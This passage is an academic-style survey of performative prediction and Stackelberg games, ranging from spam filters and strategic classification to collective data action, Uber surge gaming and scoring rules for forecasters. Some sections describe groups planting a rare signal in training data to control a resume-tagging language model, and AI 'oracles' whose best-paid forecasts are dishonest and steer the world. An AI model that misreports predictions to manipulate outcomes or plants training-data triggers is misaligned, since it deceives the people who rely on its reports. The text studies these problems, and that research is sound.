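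Frankel and Kartik prove for their model that the best commitment gives the data less weight than the fixed point does, if there is only one fixed point and its weight is positive. Near the fixed point, giving the data slightly less weight than the best fit does adds almost no error, because the error is flat at its minimum, but it reduces gaming in proportion to the change.

### What can bind a learner

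In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how people gain by restricting their own choices. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take from his work the requirements that a commitment be irreversible and that the other side reliably learn of it. The first requirement is hard to meet in software because a learner can usually replace a model in minutes.

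A fixed retraining schedule is a weak commitment because it determines only how fast the learner's advantage disappears. If the learner refits the coin's model once a year, it has the optimal risk for the first year, but has lost 64 percent of its advantage by the second and 92 percent by the third.

Never retraining can also increase risk, because the world changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the coin's own bias μ falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The frozen model, θ = 0.333, now has a risk of 0.2167. A learner who retrains ends up at the new stable model, θ = 0.1875, with a risk of 0.2148, so the former leader would have done better without its commitment.

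The learner can avoid this problem by publishing a rule for updating the model. At the coin's optimal model, θ is always 1/(1 − ε) times the bias it produces, whatever μ is. With ε = 0.2, the learner can therefore commit to refitting the model and then raising the result by a quarter. Starting from 0.333, this rule leaves θ unchanged as long as μ is 0.2. If μ falls to 0.15, the rule moves θ to 0.271, then 0.255, and on towards the new optimum at 0.25, where the risk is 0.2125. Outsiders can check whether the learner is following the rule. Kydland and Prescott similarly recommend that governments compare the effects of whole rules and choose one that works well. The learner must know ε to set the coin's rule, which will miss the optimum if ε changes.

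A regulator can bind the learner with a loose restriction. Suppose the learner may retrain as it likes but must not deploy any θ below 0.3. Retraining keeps pushing θ down, so the learner settles at 0.3, where the risk is 0.184. This preserves 84 percent of the leader's advantage. A ceiling at 0.35 would preserve none of it, because it would not stop the learner from lowering θ.

Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, analyze such partial commitments in general. The leader publicly picks one set of actions from a given list and can still choose any action in that set. If the sets are non-overlapping intervals that together cover all the actions, the leader's payoff lies between those from simultaneous play and from full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can do worse than in any outcome of simultaneous play.

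Regulation can also prevent a useful commitment. One example is a rule that probability forecasts must match observed frequencies. Perdomo and colleagues count this kind of calibration, measured against the outcomes a model leads to, among the attractions of stable models. In the coin example, only the stable model satisfies the rule, so an auditor would tell a learner who had deployed the optimal model to retrain.

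### When the population sees the model imperfectly

Schelling's other requirement is fragile. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's advantage. Conitzer and Korzhyk's game shows why. The leader wants to commit to Down, so that the follower replies Right and the leader gets 2. Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1 percent of the time.

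If the follower is certain that the leader plays Down, it treats a report of "Up" as an error and plays Right whatever the report. But then the leader can switch to Up and get 3, so Down can't be part of a pure equilibrium, one in which both players make definite choices. If the follower is certain that the leader plays Up, it ignores the reports and plays Left, and the leader's best choice is Up. Up and Left is therefore the only pure equilibrium, and it is also the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

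van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In this game, the leader plays Down 99 percent of the time. The follower plays Right after a report of "Down". After a report of "Up", a real Up and a false report are equally likely, so the follower is indifferent and can play Right 49 percent of the time. With these odds the leader is indifferent too, and it earns 1.99 on average. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of this to more players. Except for special payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game has equilibria of the slightly noisy games close to it.

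Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game is strategically the same as Conitzer and Korzhyk's, with payoffs in German marks. In three treatments, 20 leaders each played five rounds, with a different follower every round. The followers' reports were wrong 0, 1 or 10 percent of the time, depending on the treatment.

| Error rate of reports | Leaders who committed, round 1 | Leaders who committed, round 5 |
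|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In an additional session with 10 percent errors, 9 of 11 leaders were committing by the tenth round. In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, followers ignore reports and always give the reply that leaders dislike. In the noisy treatments, followers who received a report of commitment gave that reply in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly took the reports at face value, and leaders learned to rely on this. (Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the noiseless treatment switched out of boredom.)

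A similar difficulty arises if the follower has to pay to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small observation cost can make equilibrium payoffs the same as if the leader's move were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to observe it, and the unobserved leader then has no reason to stick to its commitment. The value of commitment returns if players sometimes make mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also survive among fully rational players. In his contest, followers choose how precisely to observe, at a cost that depends on the precision, and a mixed equilibrium exists that fully preserves the value of commitment.

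For predictive models, Bagwell's argument applies only if people infer the model from what they know about the learner. A borrower who pays a higher interest rate because of the model is more likely to default whatever the borrower believes about it. Applicants who change their features in advance do have to guess. Suppose that the coin's population gives weight w to the model it observes and weight 1 − w to the model it expected:

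q = 0.2 + 0.2(wθ + (1 − w)θᵉ)

Changing θ now moves the bias only w times as much as before. If expectations prove correct, the learner settles at θ = 0.2/(0.8 − 0.2w). Bagwell's followers, who are certain of what to expect, have w = 0, which gives the stable model. At w = 1/2, the learner settles at 0.286 and keeps two thirds of its advantage. For a population like this, the value of commitment falls gradually as visibility worsens.

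### Committing to a lottery

In a finite game, the leader's best commitment is often a lottery. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find it efficiently by solving a separate linear program for each possible reply by the follower. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's game, the best commitment that leads the follower to play Left earns the leader 1, and the best one that leads the follower to play Right is the even lottery described earlier, which earns 2.5.

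Von Stengel and Zamir proved that such a leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and Conitzer and Korzhyk later found an easier proof. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, show that, barring ties, if the best commitment in a finite game is a single action, that action is part of a Nash equilibrium. So when commitment can earn the leader more than every Nash equilibrium does, the best commitment is randomized. This doesn't carry over to the coin example, where θ varies continuously and the optimal model beats the stable one without randomizing.

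In prediction, a lottery helps only if people respond to the odds before the learner draws a model. With the stable mixtures described earlier, they respond to the model drawn. Consider a university where half of the applicants are qualified and hold a certificate. Forging one costs the others half of what admission is worth to them. If the university admits everyone with a certificate, everyone gets one, and half of its decisions are wrong. No other deterministic rule does better. If it admits half of the certificate holders by lottery, forging is no longer worthwhile. It then rejects all the unqualified applicants and half of the qualified ones, so three quarters of its decisions are correct.

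*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) proves that whenever a randomized classifier is more accurate than every deterministic one, the institution will be tempted to depart from it after people have responded, because doing so would improve accuracy. In the example, nobody forges a certificate, so the university could admit all certificate holders and make no mistakes, but the next year everyone would have a certificate.

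Randomizing can also save people effort. In a second example from Braverman and Garg, each applicant has a feature between 1 and 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Raising the feature by 1 takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A cutoff of 52 is perfectly accurate, because reaching it from 49 takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. But applicants at 50 and 51 have to make efforts equal to two thirds and one third of that value to be accepted. Suppose the institution instead accepts people at 49 with probability 1/3, people at 50 with probability 2/3, and everyone above 50. Then nobody gains by moving. If there is one applicant at each level and a wrong decision counts as much as one acceptance is worth, the total loss from errors and wasted effort falls from 1 to 2/3. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, nobody gains by moving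 under the rule that maximizes accuracy minus the wasted effort of qualified people.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, confirm that the best randomized classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one. They also show that when it is learned from data, the excess risk shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary classification. The practical obstacles are that the law may require equal treatment of identical applicants and that an institution has to resist the temptation described above.

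Braverman and Garg therefore suggest limiting what the institution can see. Suppose that the university has a one-in-four chance of misreading whether an application contains a certificate, real or forged. If it admits everyone who appears to have one, forging raises an applicant's chance of admission from 25 to 75 percent, which is just too little to make forging worthwhile. Nobody forges, and three quarters of the decisions are correct, as with the lottery. Unlike with the lottery, the university has no reason to change its rule, because an applicant who appears to have a certificate is qualified with probability 3/4. The noise substitutes for a commitment, and a regulator can enforce it by restricting the data that the institution receives.

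### Rules that people learn from examples

People can't observe a lottery directly. At best, they see a record of the learner's past actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees N past actions and plays the best response to their frequencies. Unlike Bagwell's follower, this one doesn't doubt that the leader is committed and only has to infer what the commitment is.

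In Conitzer and Korzhyk's game, the ideal lottery performs badly against such a follower. If the leader plays Up half the time and N is odd, Up makes up more than half of the record with probability 1/2. The follower then plays Left, which lowers the leader's payoff by 2. The table shows the leader's average payoff.

| Probability of Up | N = 25 | N = 101 | Follower knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
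| 50 percent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 percent | 2.09 | 2.36 | 2.4 |
| 30 percent | 2.27 | 2.30 | 2.3 |
| 0 percent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A longer record doesn't remove the even lottery's shortfall, because the lottery lies exactly on the boundary between the two replies. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that such a shortfall persists for all large N when the leader has two actions, the ideal commitment is a lottery, and the leader's payoff jumps there. They move the commitment slightly away from the boundary, by less as N grows, and the gap to the ideal payoff then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In simulated security games, where a defender protects one of five targets, these adjusted commitments did much better on average than the ideal one. A commitment to a definite action needs no adjustment, since every entry in the record is the same.

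Applicants who don't know a classifier may also try to learn it from examples. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error of a hidden classifier minus that of a published one, when the institution designs both to withstand manipulation. The paper gives a condition under which this price is positive, which means the institution should publish its classifier.

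Secrecy can backfire for the school that counts books. With a published cutoff of 150, it makes no errors. If it keeps that cutoff secret and families guess 140, those who can afford it buy only enough books to reach 140, and the school rejects every qualified family that started with 101 to 149. If families guess 160 instead, those with 111 or more buy enough and get in, but those with 101 to 110 give up, although they are qualified. The robust cutoff works only because families know exactly what it takes to reach it. Secrecy would serve the school better if it stopped families from buying any books, since a cutoff of 101 would then make no errors. Braverman and Garg doubt that institutions can count on this, because some information always leaks out.

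### Nash and Stackelberg spam filters

The earliest large comparison of the two solutions in prediction was about email spam. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, treated the spam filter as the leader and all senders as a single follower. They preferred this to a simultaneous game because spammers can probe a filter before they write. A filter designed for a Nash equilibrium can also do badly if there are several equilibria, or if the senders don't play the expected one.

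They used four email collections, with between 75,000 and 170,000 messages each. They used the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection for training and the rest for testing. They trained every method 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and divided the test messages into 20 consecutive periods, which gives 80 comparisons for each pair of methods across the four collections. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter catches. The table counts only statistically significant differences.

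| Filter | Wins and losses against the Nash filter | Wins and losses against ordinary logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic sender loss | 16 to 14 | 57 to 5 |
| Stackelberg, linear sender loss | 17 to 33 | 48 to 6 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case senders | 2 to 57 | 29 to 0 |
| Nash | – | 72 to 0 |

The three Stackelberg filters differ in what they assume about senders. The worst-case filter assumes that senders want to maximize the filter's loss. The filters with linear and logistic losses assume that senders want a low spam score, and under the logistic loss, senders care little about lowering a score that is already low. The choice among these assumptions affected performance far more than the order of moves did. The best Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter performed about equally well, and both did much better than ordinary logistic regression on the three collections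 that covered several years. On the fourth, which covered only three months, most methods performed similarly.

The experiment didn't measure the value of commitment, however, because Brückner and Scheffer never deployed the filters. The senders of the test messages were responding to whatever filters were in use at the time. The results show which assumptions about senders produced filters that stayed accurate over time. To compare the equilibria, one would have to deploy each filter and let spammers respond to it.

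## Which side moves first

Brückner and Scheffer treated the spam filter as the leader, which makes sense if the filter stays in place for months. But suppose the email provider retrains it every couple of hours, and spammers rewrite their emails only once a week. The old filter then handles a new kind of email for a few hours, and filters trained on similar emails handle it for the rest of the week. Spammers who understand this will write whatever does best against the retrained filter, which makes them the leader and the filter the follower.

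*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) uses this example to argue that relative speed determines the order of moves. The side that updates more slowly leads, because the other side has time to adapt to each update before the next one. When the population leads, there is a third outcome besides the stable and optimal models. In this outcome, the population's Stackelberg equilibrium, the population chooses the distribution Q that gives it the highest payoff once the learner has fitted a model to Q.

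The distribution map does not determine this third outcome. Suppose the coin's population can choose any bias q between 0 and 1/2, knowing that the learner will reply with θ = q. Under the invented distance payoff, the population chooses 0.25, which is the stable solution. If we add θ to that payoff, it chooses 1/2, so the feature X predicts every outcome perfectly and the learner's loss is zero. If we subtract θ, it chooses 0, and the loss is 0.25. All three payoffs produce the same map, so we can't tell what a leading population would do without knowing its actual payoff.

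### How the slower side comes to lead

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs, in which the slower side moves once at the start and the faster side then updates many times. They prove one convergence result for each order of moves, assuming that best responses and both Stackelberg equilibria are unique.

In the first result, the learner is slower. In each epoch it deploys a randomly altered version of its model, waits for the population to respond, and uses the loss to estimate which way to move. The population must be a no-regret learner, which here means that its average payoff within a long epoch approaches the best it could get against the deployed model. If the performative risk is convex and changes at a limited rate, and the loss is bounded, the learner approaches the optimal model, and its average excess risk over T epochs shrinks at least as fast as √d/T^(1/4), where d is the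 number of parameters. When the population improves by gradient steps on a well-behaved payoff, epochs of a fixed length are enough, because the population starts each epoch where it ended the last one.

In the second result, the learner is faster and only has to retrain until its model fits the current data. The population has the harder task of making its average payoff approach the best it could get from any single choice, counting the learner's reply to that choice. If the population's behavior also depends continuously on what has happened before, both sides' average losses approach those at the population's equilibrium.

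The population doesn't need to know how the learner works, since it can try different behavior and keep what works best after retraining. Still, the proof depends heavily on the assumption that the population judges its choices by their results after the learner retrains. Being slow gives the population the opportunity to lead, but a slow population that only does what is best against the current model doesn't meet this assumption.

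### A problem in which both sides prefer the population to lead

The main example of Zrnic and colleagues is a linear regression, which is easiest to follow with one feature. An applicant's original feature x₀ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is y = x₀ + noise. Applicants can shift the feature by an amount μ of at most B = 2 in either direction, which does not change y. The learner sees only the shifted feature x, forecasts θx, and bears half the squared error. Leaving out the noise,

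learner's loss = ½(1 − θ)² + ½μ²θ²

The first term penalizes giving the feature too little weight, and the second penalizes the error caused by the shift. The population wants high forecasts, and the shift raises the average forecast by μθ.

If the learner moves first, the population responds to any positive θ by shifting the full 2, so the loss is ½(1 − θ)² + 2θ². The loss is lowest at θ = 0.2, where it equals 0.4 and the population gains 0.4.

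Now suppose the population leads. The learner's best fit to a shift of μ is

θ = 1/(1 + μ²)

so the population gains μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1. The learner replies with θ = 0.5. Its loss is only 0.25, and the population gains 0.5.

| Situation | Shift μ | Model θ | Learner's loss | Population's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Population leads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
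| Population shifts further before the learner reacts | 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |

A leading population limits its shift because a smaller shift leaves the feature more informative, so the learner gives it more weight. The difference between leading and following is greater with a larger budget. At B = 10, the population gains only 0.1 when the learner leads, but still gains 0.5 when the population leads.

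The Nash equilibrium of this game is the same as the learner's Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, θ must be the best fit to some shift μ, so it equals 1/(1 + μ²), which is always positive. The population's best response to a positive θ is μ = 2, and the best fit to μ = 2 is θ = 0.2, so this pair is the only Nash equilibrium. The model θ = 0.2 is therefore both stable and optimal. The steering term is zero because a small change in θ doesn't change the shift. Someone who compared only stable and optimal models would conclude that the order of moves makes no difference here, and would miss an outcome that both sides prefer.

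Both players have these preferences because the population's best response to any model is also the shift that hurts the learner most. If the population commits to a smaller shift, the learner can keep θ = 0.2 and lose no more than it would by leading, so following can't hurt it. The population can commit to the full shift and get θ = 0.2 in reply, so leading can't hurt it either. Zrnic and colleagues prove the same result for logistic regression when only people with a negative outcome change their features.

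If B is 1 or less, the population uses its whole budget in either order and the outcomes coincide. The linear example also depends on the model having no constant term. A learner that could subtract a constant from every forecast would cancel the average shift and set θ = 1, so the population would gain nothing in either order. In the logistic problem, a constant would not cancel the shift, because only some people move.

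Moving second does not help every learner either. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's game, if the column player commits first, it chooses Left and the row player replies with Up. The row player then gets 1, less than the 2 it gets by committing first to Down.

Zrnic and colleagues simulated the logistic problem with 100 cases and a single feature, centered at 2 for positive cases and at −2 for negative ones. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs, and the faster side made 200 updates per epoch. With a budget of 2 and either 10 or 50 percent positive cases, both sides did clearly better when the population led. With 90 percent positive cases, or a budget of 1, the two equilibria coincided.

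A second set of simulations, with two features and epochs of 100 updates, replaced the population's fixed budget with a penalty of λ/2 times the square of its shift. At λ = 1 both sides again preferred the population to lead. At λ = 20 the difference was smaller, and it vanished when 90 percent of cases were positive. In all these simulations a single optimizer chose the shift for everyone, so they show that simple learning rules can reach the population's equilibrium, but not that separate individuals would reach it.

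### What fast retraining leads to

Fast retraining is usually described as a way to reach a stable model. In the regression example, it leads to θ = 0.2 if the population responds to each model as if it were permanent, and to θ = 0.5 if the population anticipates the retraining.

The model θ = 0.5 is not stable under the distribution map, because people who took it as given would shift by 2. The learner may not notice this, because refitting to the current data yields θ = 0.5 again, which is the usual check for stability. If the learner stopped retraining because its model no longer changed, the population could shift by 2 without the learner responding, and the loss would jump from 0.25 to 0.625.

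The learner in the coin example had to resist retraining to keep its advantage. Here the prospect of retraining keeps the population's shift small, and the learner does best by committing to retrain quickly.

Much recent work leaves this possibility out. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), which adds data shifts unrelated to the model, describes earlier retraining methods as ending at either a stable or an optimal model. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that in most earlier studies, the institution deploys one algorithm and users respond once. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) models people moving through a series of increasingly difficult classifiers, but its long-run results apply to people who consider only the immediate payoff.

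### When a crowd can act as one leader

The regression example treats the population as a single player, but an individual applicant has a different incentive. One person's data hardly affect the model, so when everyone else shifts by 1 and the learner deploys θ = 0.5, an applicant who shifts by 2 gains 1 instead of 0.5. If everyone does the same, each applicant gains only 0.4.

We can calculate how large an organized group must be to escape this. Suppose a share α of applicants agree on a common shift m, and the others each shift by 2. The learner's best fit depends on the average squared shift, so

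θ = 1/(1 + αm² + 4(1 − α))

Each member gains mθ. As long as α is below 5/8, members do best to shift by the full 2, like everyone else. A larger group gains by shifting less.

| Share in the group | Members' shift | Model θ | Member's gain | Outsider's gain | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 62.5 percent | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 80 percent | 1.5 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.361 |
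| 90 percent | 1.25 | 0.357 | 0.445 | 0.714 | 0.321 |
| Everyone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (a lone defector) | 0.25 |

Even a successful group is fragile, because outsiders always gain more than members.

Other goals need far fewer people. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study groups that coordinate changes to their data in order to influence a firm's model, and describe their approach as a reversal of strategic classification. In one strategy, members add an unusual signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and attach the label they want the model to associate with it. The strategy succeeds on a new case if adding the signal makes the model predict that label. Against a firm that learns the best possible classifier,

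success rate ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. If one ordinary case in 100,000 carries it, a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. Among cases with the signal, the group's data outnumber everyone else's by about 100 to 1, so the classifier that fits the data best has to follow the group.

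Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tags resumes with up to ten IT skills. When the group inserted a rare formatting symbol every 20 words and changed the label, it consistently controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training resumes. When members could change only the text, and only on resumes that already had the target label, they needed about 10 percent of those resumes to get the label included in the model's predictions, and they could not reliably make it the top prediction. Training the model longer made both strategies more successful, because a learner that fits its data more closely is a more predictable follower.

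The two cases require such different numbers because the resume group adds its signal to a part of the data that is otherwise almost empty, while the applicants have to change an average to which everyone contributes.

Controlling predictions is useful only if predictions affect outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider a platform where sellers earn β more revenue when the model promotes them. A group whose signal doesn't reduce its ordinary revenue gains at least β times its success rate. They cite later work on using collective strategies to get underrepresented artists more exposure on music platforms and to raise ride-hailing prices.

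Groups also have to form and know what to do. Suppose that joining costs c and that outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit S(α) that members receive. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues show that joining then pays if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

so a group that grows past this threshold sustains itself. The regression example has no such threshold, since outsiders there receive more than members, and the group would need some way to enforce its agreement. On the question of knowledge, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members can pool their data to estimate which strategy will work and how well. A larger number of members gives better estimates, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable. When several groups target the same classifier, as in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), each group's guaranteed success depends on the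 sizes of the others as well as its own. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends such guarantees to groups that have to estimate what they need from samples.

### Drivers who log off together

Zrnic and colleagues point to ride-share drivers as a real population that leads. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, used interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers regain autonomy from the company's algorithms, including by gaming them. *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, a television station's report by Youn and Theodorou (2019), describes a case at Reagan National Airport near Washington. A driver said that everyone turned off their apps five minutes before a plane landed, waited for fares to surge by $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and then turned the apps back on. Lyft said such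 behavior could lead to deactivation, and Uber said it was not widespread.

*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch et al., 2020) analyzes drivers' incentives with a game between two drivers. If one logs off, the fare rises, but the other is sure to get a customer, and the one who logged off gets one only if there is a second. If both log off, the fare rises further, and they share the customers equally when they return. The table shows a driver's expected earnings in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas with an average of 1.5 customers and a base fare of 1.

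| Maximum surge fee | Both stay online | One stays online, one logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 each | 1.10 and 0.55 | 0.975 each |
| 1 | 0.75 each | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1.5 each |
| 2 | 0.75 each | 1.67 and 0.83 | 2.25 each |

In the first row, the drivers would do best by logging off together, but each earns more by staying online whatever the other does. In the second row, logging off pays only if the other driver does it too, so they need to trust each other. In the third row, each driver gains by logging off whatever the other does, so they log off together without having to organize. A low limit on surge fees therefore discourages log-offs in this example. But Schröder and colleagues find that a limit can encourage log-offs when customers are very sensitive to price, because high fares then drive away the customers the drivers were waiting for.

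They also recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At the Washington airport, evening surges did not follow the number of arriving passengers. Several other places, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, had similar short, repeated surges. The evidence is indirect because the data do not show which drivers were online.

The drivers clearly anticipate the pricing algorithm, but they don't fit the rule that the slower side leads. A Stackelberg leader can't change its choice after the follower has responded. The drivers reverse theirs by logging back on after the algorithm has raised the fare, and they profit because they can accept a customer before it lowers the fare again. If the algorithm adjusted fares the moment they logged on, the surge would end before they could use it.

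### Misleading a learner that tries to lead

A population that plans ahead can also gain influence when the learner is formally the leader. People who know that the learner is testing how they respond to different models can mislead it by changing their responses. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under several assumptions about how the leader learns, a follower can always compute a near-optimal set of false payoffs to act on.

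In Conitzer and Korzhyk's game, the leader's best mixed strategy is to play Up half the time, which earns the leader 2.5 and the follower 0.5. Suppose that while the leader is experimenting, the follower plays Right only if the chance of Up is at most 10 percent. The leader concludes that playing Up more often would make the follower switch to Left, so it settles for 2.1, and the follower's payoff rises to 0.9. To keep up the deception, however, the follower has to play Left when the leader tries a 30 percent chance of Up, and get 0.3 instead of the 0.7 it would get from Right.

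Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this price to protect the learner. Suppose the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it counts each round's payoff at a fraction γ of the previous round's. If the learner acts on what it observes only after a delay of D rounds, a false response can't bring any benefit before then. Everything the follower can earn from that point on is worth at most

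γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

so it will never give up more than this in the current round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 31 rounds is enough to prevent the sacrifice of 0.4 in the example. A longer delay makes responses more honest but slows down learning, and the learner still has to tolerate small errors.

This supports the link between slowness and leadership, but it concerns a single long-lived follower whose responses shape what the learner does. In a large population, an individual applicant has little to gain from misleading the learner, so the delay matters mainly against organized groups and very large participants. The follower may also still be learning its own preferences. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) studies leaders and followers who both learn as they play, so the leader has to adapt to changing responses. It evaluates algorithms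 by the larger of the two sides' regrets.

Waiting also lets a side lead only if the other side doesn't wait longer. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the population's speed is fixed and that the learner can choose its own. If both could choose, and both wanted to lead, each would try to update less often than the other. Zrnic and colleagues note that this might prevent any interaction at all.

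## Forecasters paid for accuracy

An economist who publishes the chance of a recession is also a learner, whose whole model is a single probability. Suppose this forecaster earns money only for accuracy, and let f(p) be the true chance of the event once people have read the forecast p. For the coin with X = +1, f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. A forecaster who foresees the response, as a Stackelberg leader does, can often earn more by publishing a p that differs from f(p) than by telling the truth.

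### How to pay for a probability

A scoring rule fixes the payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome earns the most on average by reporting the chances it believes in, and less by reporting anything else. One such rule is the quadratic rule. If the forecast gives each outcome j the probability pⱼ and outcome i occurs, the payment is

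2pᵢ − (sum of all pⱼ²)

A forecast of 75 percent heads earns 0.875 if the coin lands heads and −0.125 if it lands tails. (With two outcomes, the payment is always 1 minus twice the squared error.) If the true chances are q, the average payment is

S(p, q) = (sum of all qⱼ²) − (sum of all (pⱼ − qⱼ)²)

The two sums correspond to the two parts of the expected squared loss. The first is larger when the outcome is easier to predict, and the second penalizes errors. A forecaster who can't affect q can't change the first sum, so they earn the most by forecasting honestly. If the forecast influences q, they can also raise their pay by steering the outcome to be more predictable. For the coin, a forecast of 75 percent matches the true chance it leads to and earns 0.625 on average. A forecast of 83.3 percent leads to a true chance of 76.7 percent but earns 0.633.

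In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world in this way. Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson then studied the problem for arbitrary responses f in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Their motivation is a proposal to make advanced AI safer by building "oracles", systems that only answer questions.

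### The oracle game

In their oracle game, two players each report a probability distribution at the same time. The first reports p and the second reports q, and their payoffs are

first player: S(p, q)

second player: S(q, f(p))

The first player does best by matching the second. The second does best by matching the true chances that follow if p is published.

A forecast p is part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it comes true, meaning that p = f(p). Because the rule is strictly proper, the second player's only best response to p is q = f(p), and the first player's only best response to q is p = q. Both conditions hold in a Nash equilibrium (p, q), so p = f(p). Conversely, if p = f(p) and the second player also reports p, each report is the only best response to the other, so (p, p) is a Nash equilibrium. For the coin, the conditions p = q and q = 0.6 + 0.2p hold together only when p =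 q = 0.75.

If the first player instead moves before the second, the second replies with q = f(p), so the first chooses p to maximize S(p, f(p)). For the coin, this gives 83.3 percent.

The second player could be part of the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that tries to match its report to its model of the world, while that model updates to account for the report. The second player's payoff is also less arbitrary than it may look. Under the quadratic rule, it equals minus the squared distance between q and f(p), plus a term that only the first player can change, so it gives the second player the same incentives as the distance payoff invented earlier for the coin.

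### How far the best-paid forecast is from the truth

With two outcomes, let p stand for the probability of the first, and let G(q) be the average payment for an honest forecast when the true chance is q. For every strictly proper rule, G is a strictly convex curve, and the average payment for any report p lies on the tangent to this curve at p:

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

If we substitute f(p) for q, the slope of the forecaster's payment is

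G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p)

The first part is the learning term and the second is the steering term, with signs reversed because the forecaster maximizes a payment instead of minimizing a loss. Unless the best-paid report is 0 or 1, the two parts sum to zero there, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

The left side is the forecast's error, and the right side is the strength of the response times a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. For the quadratic rule, the ratio is p − 1/2, so the coin's forecast is off by 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067.

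The formula also shows that the best-paid forecast is rarely honest. The error is zero only if small changes in the forecast have no effect, or if the report is the one at which an honest forecaster earns least, which is 1/2 for the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a smooth f drawn at random from a sufficiently varied distribution, the best-paid report has probability zero of being both honest and strictly between the extremes.

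The error can be large. Suppose f is a straight line with slope 1/2 and the only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 51 percent. Under the quadratic rule, the best-paid report is 100 percent, although the event then happens only 75.5 percent of the time.

With two outcomes, the designer of the scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small by making G′/G″ small everywhere. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K. With K = 20, the coin's forecaster reports 76.25 percent and the true chance is 75.25 percent. The designer only needs to know an upper limit on how strongly people respond.

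But this rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. Overstating the chance by one percentage point costs the forecaster about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is 75 percent as when it is 25 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the ratio of stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They point out that an AI trained with such a rule may predict poorly where the stakes are low, and that it is unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for one forecast and a few cents for another.

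### Three or more outcomes

With three or more outcomes, even an impractical rule can't make the error arbitrarily small, because the forecaster can misreport the probability of one outcome to influence the probability of another.

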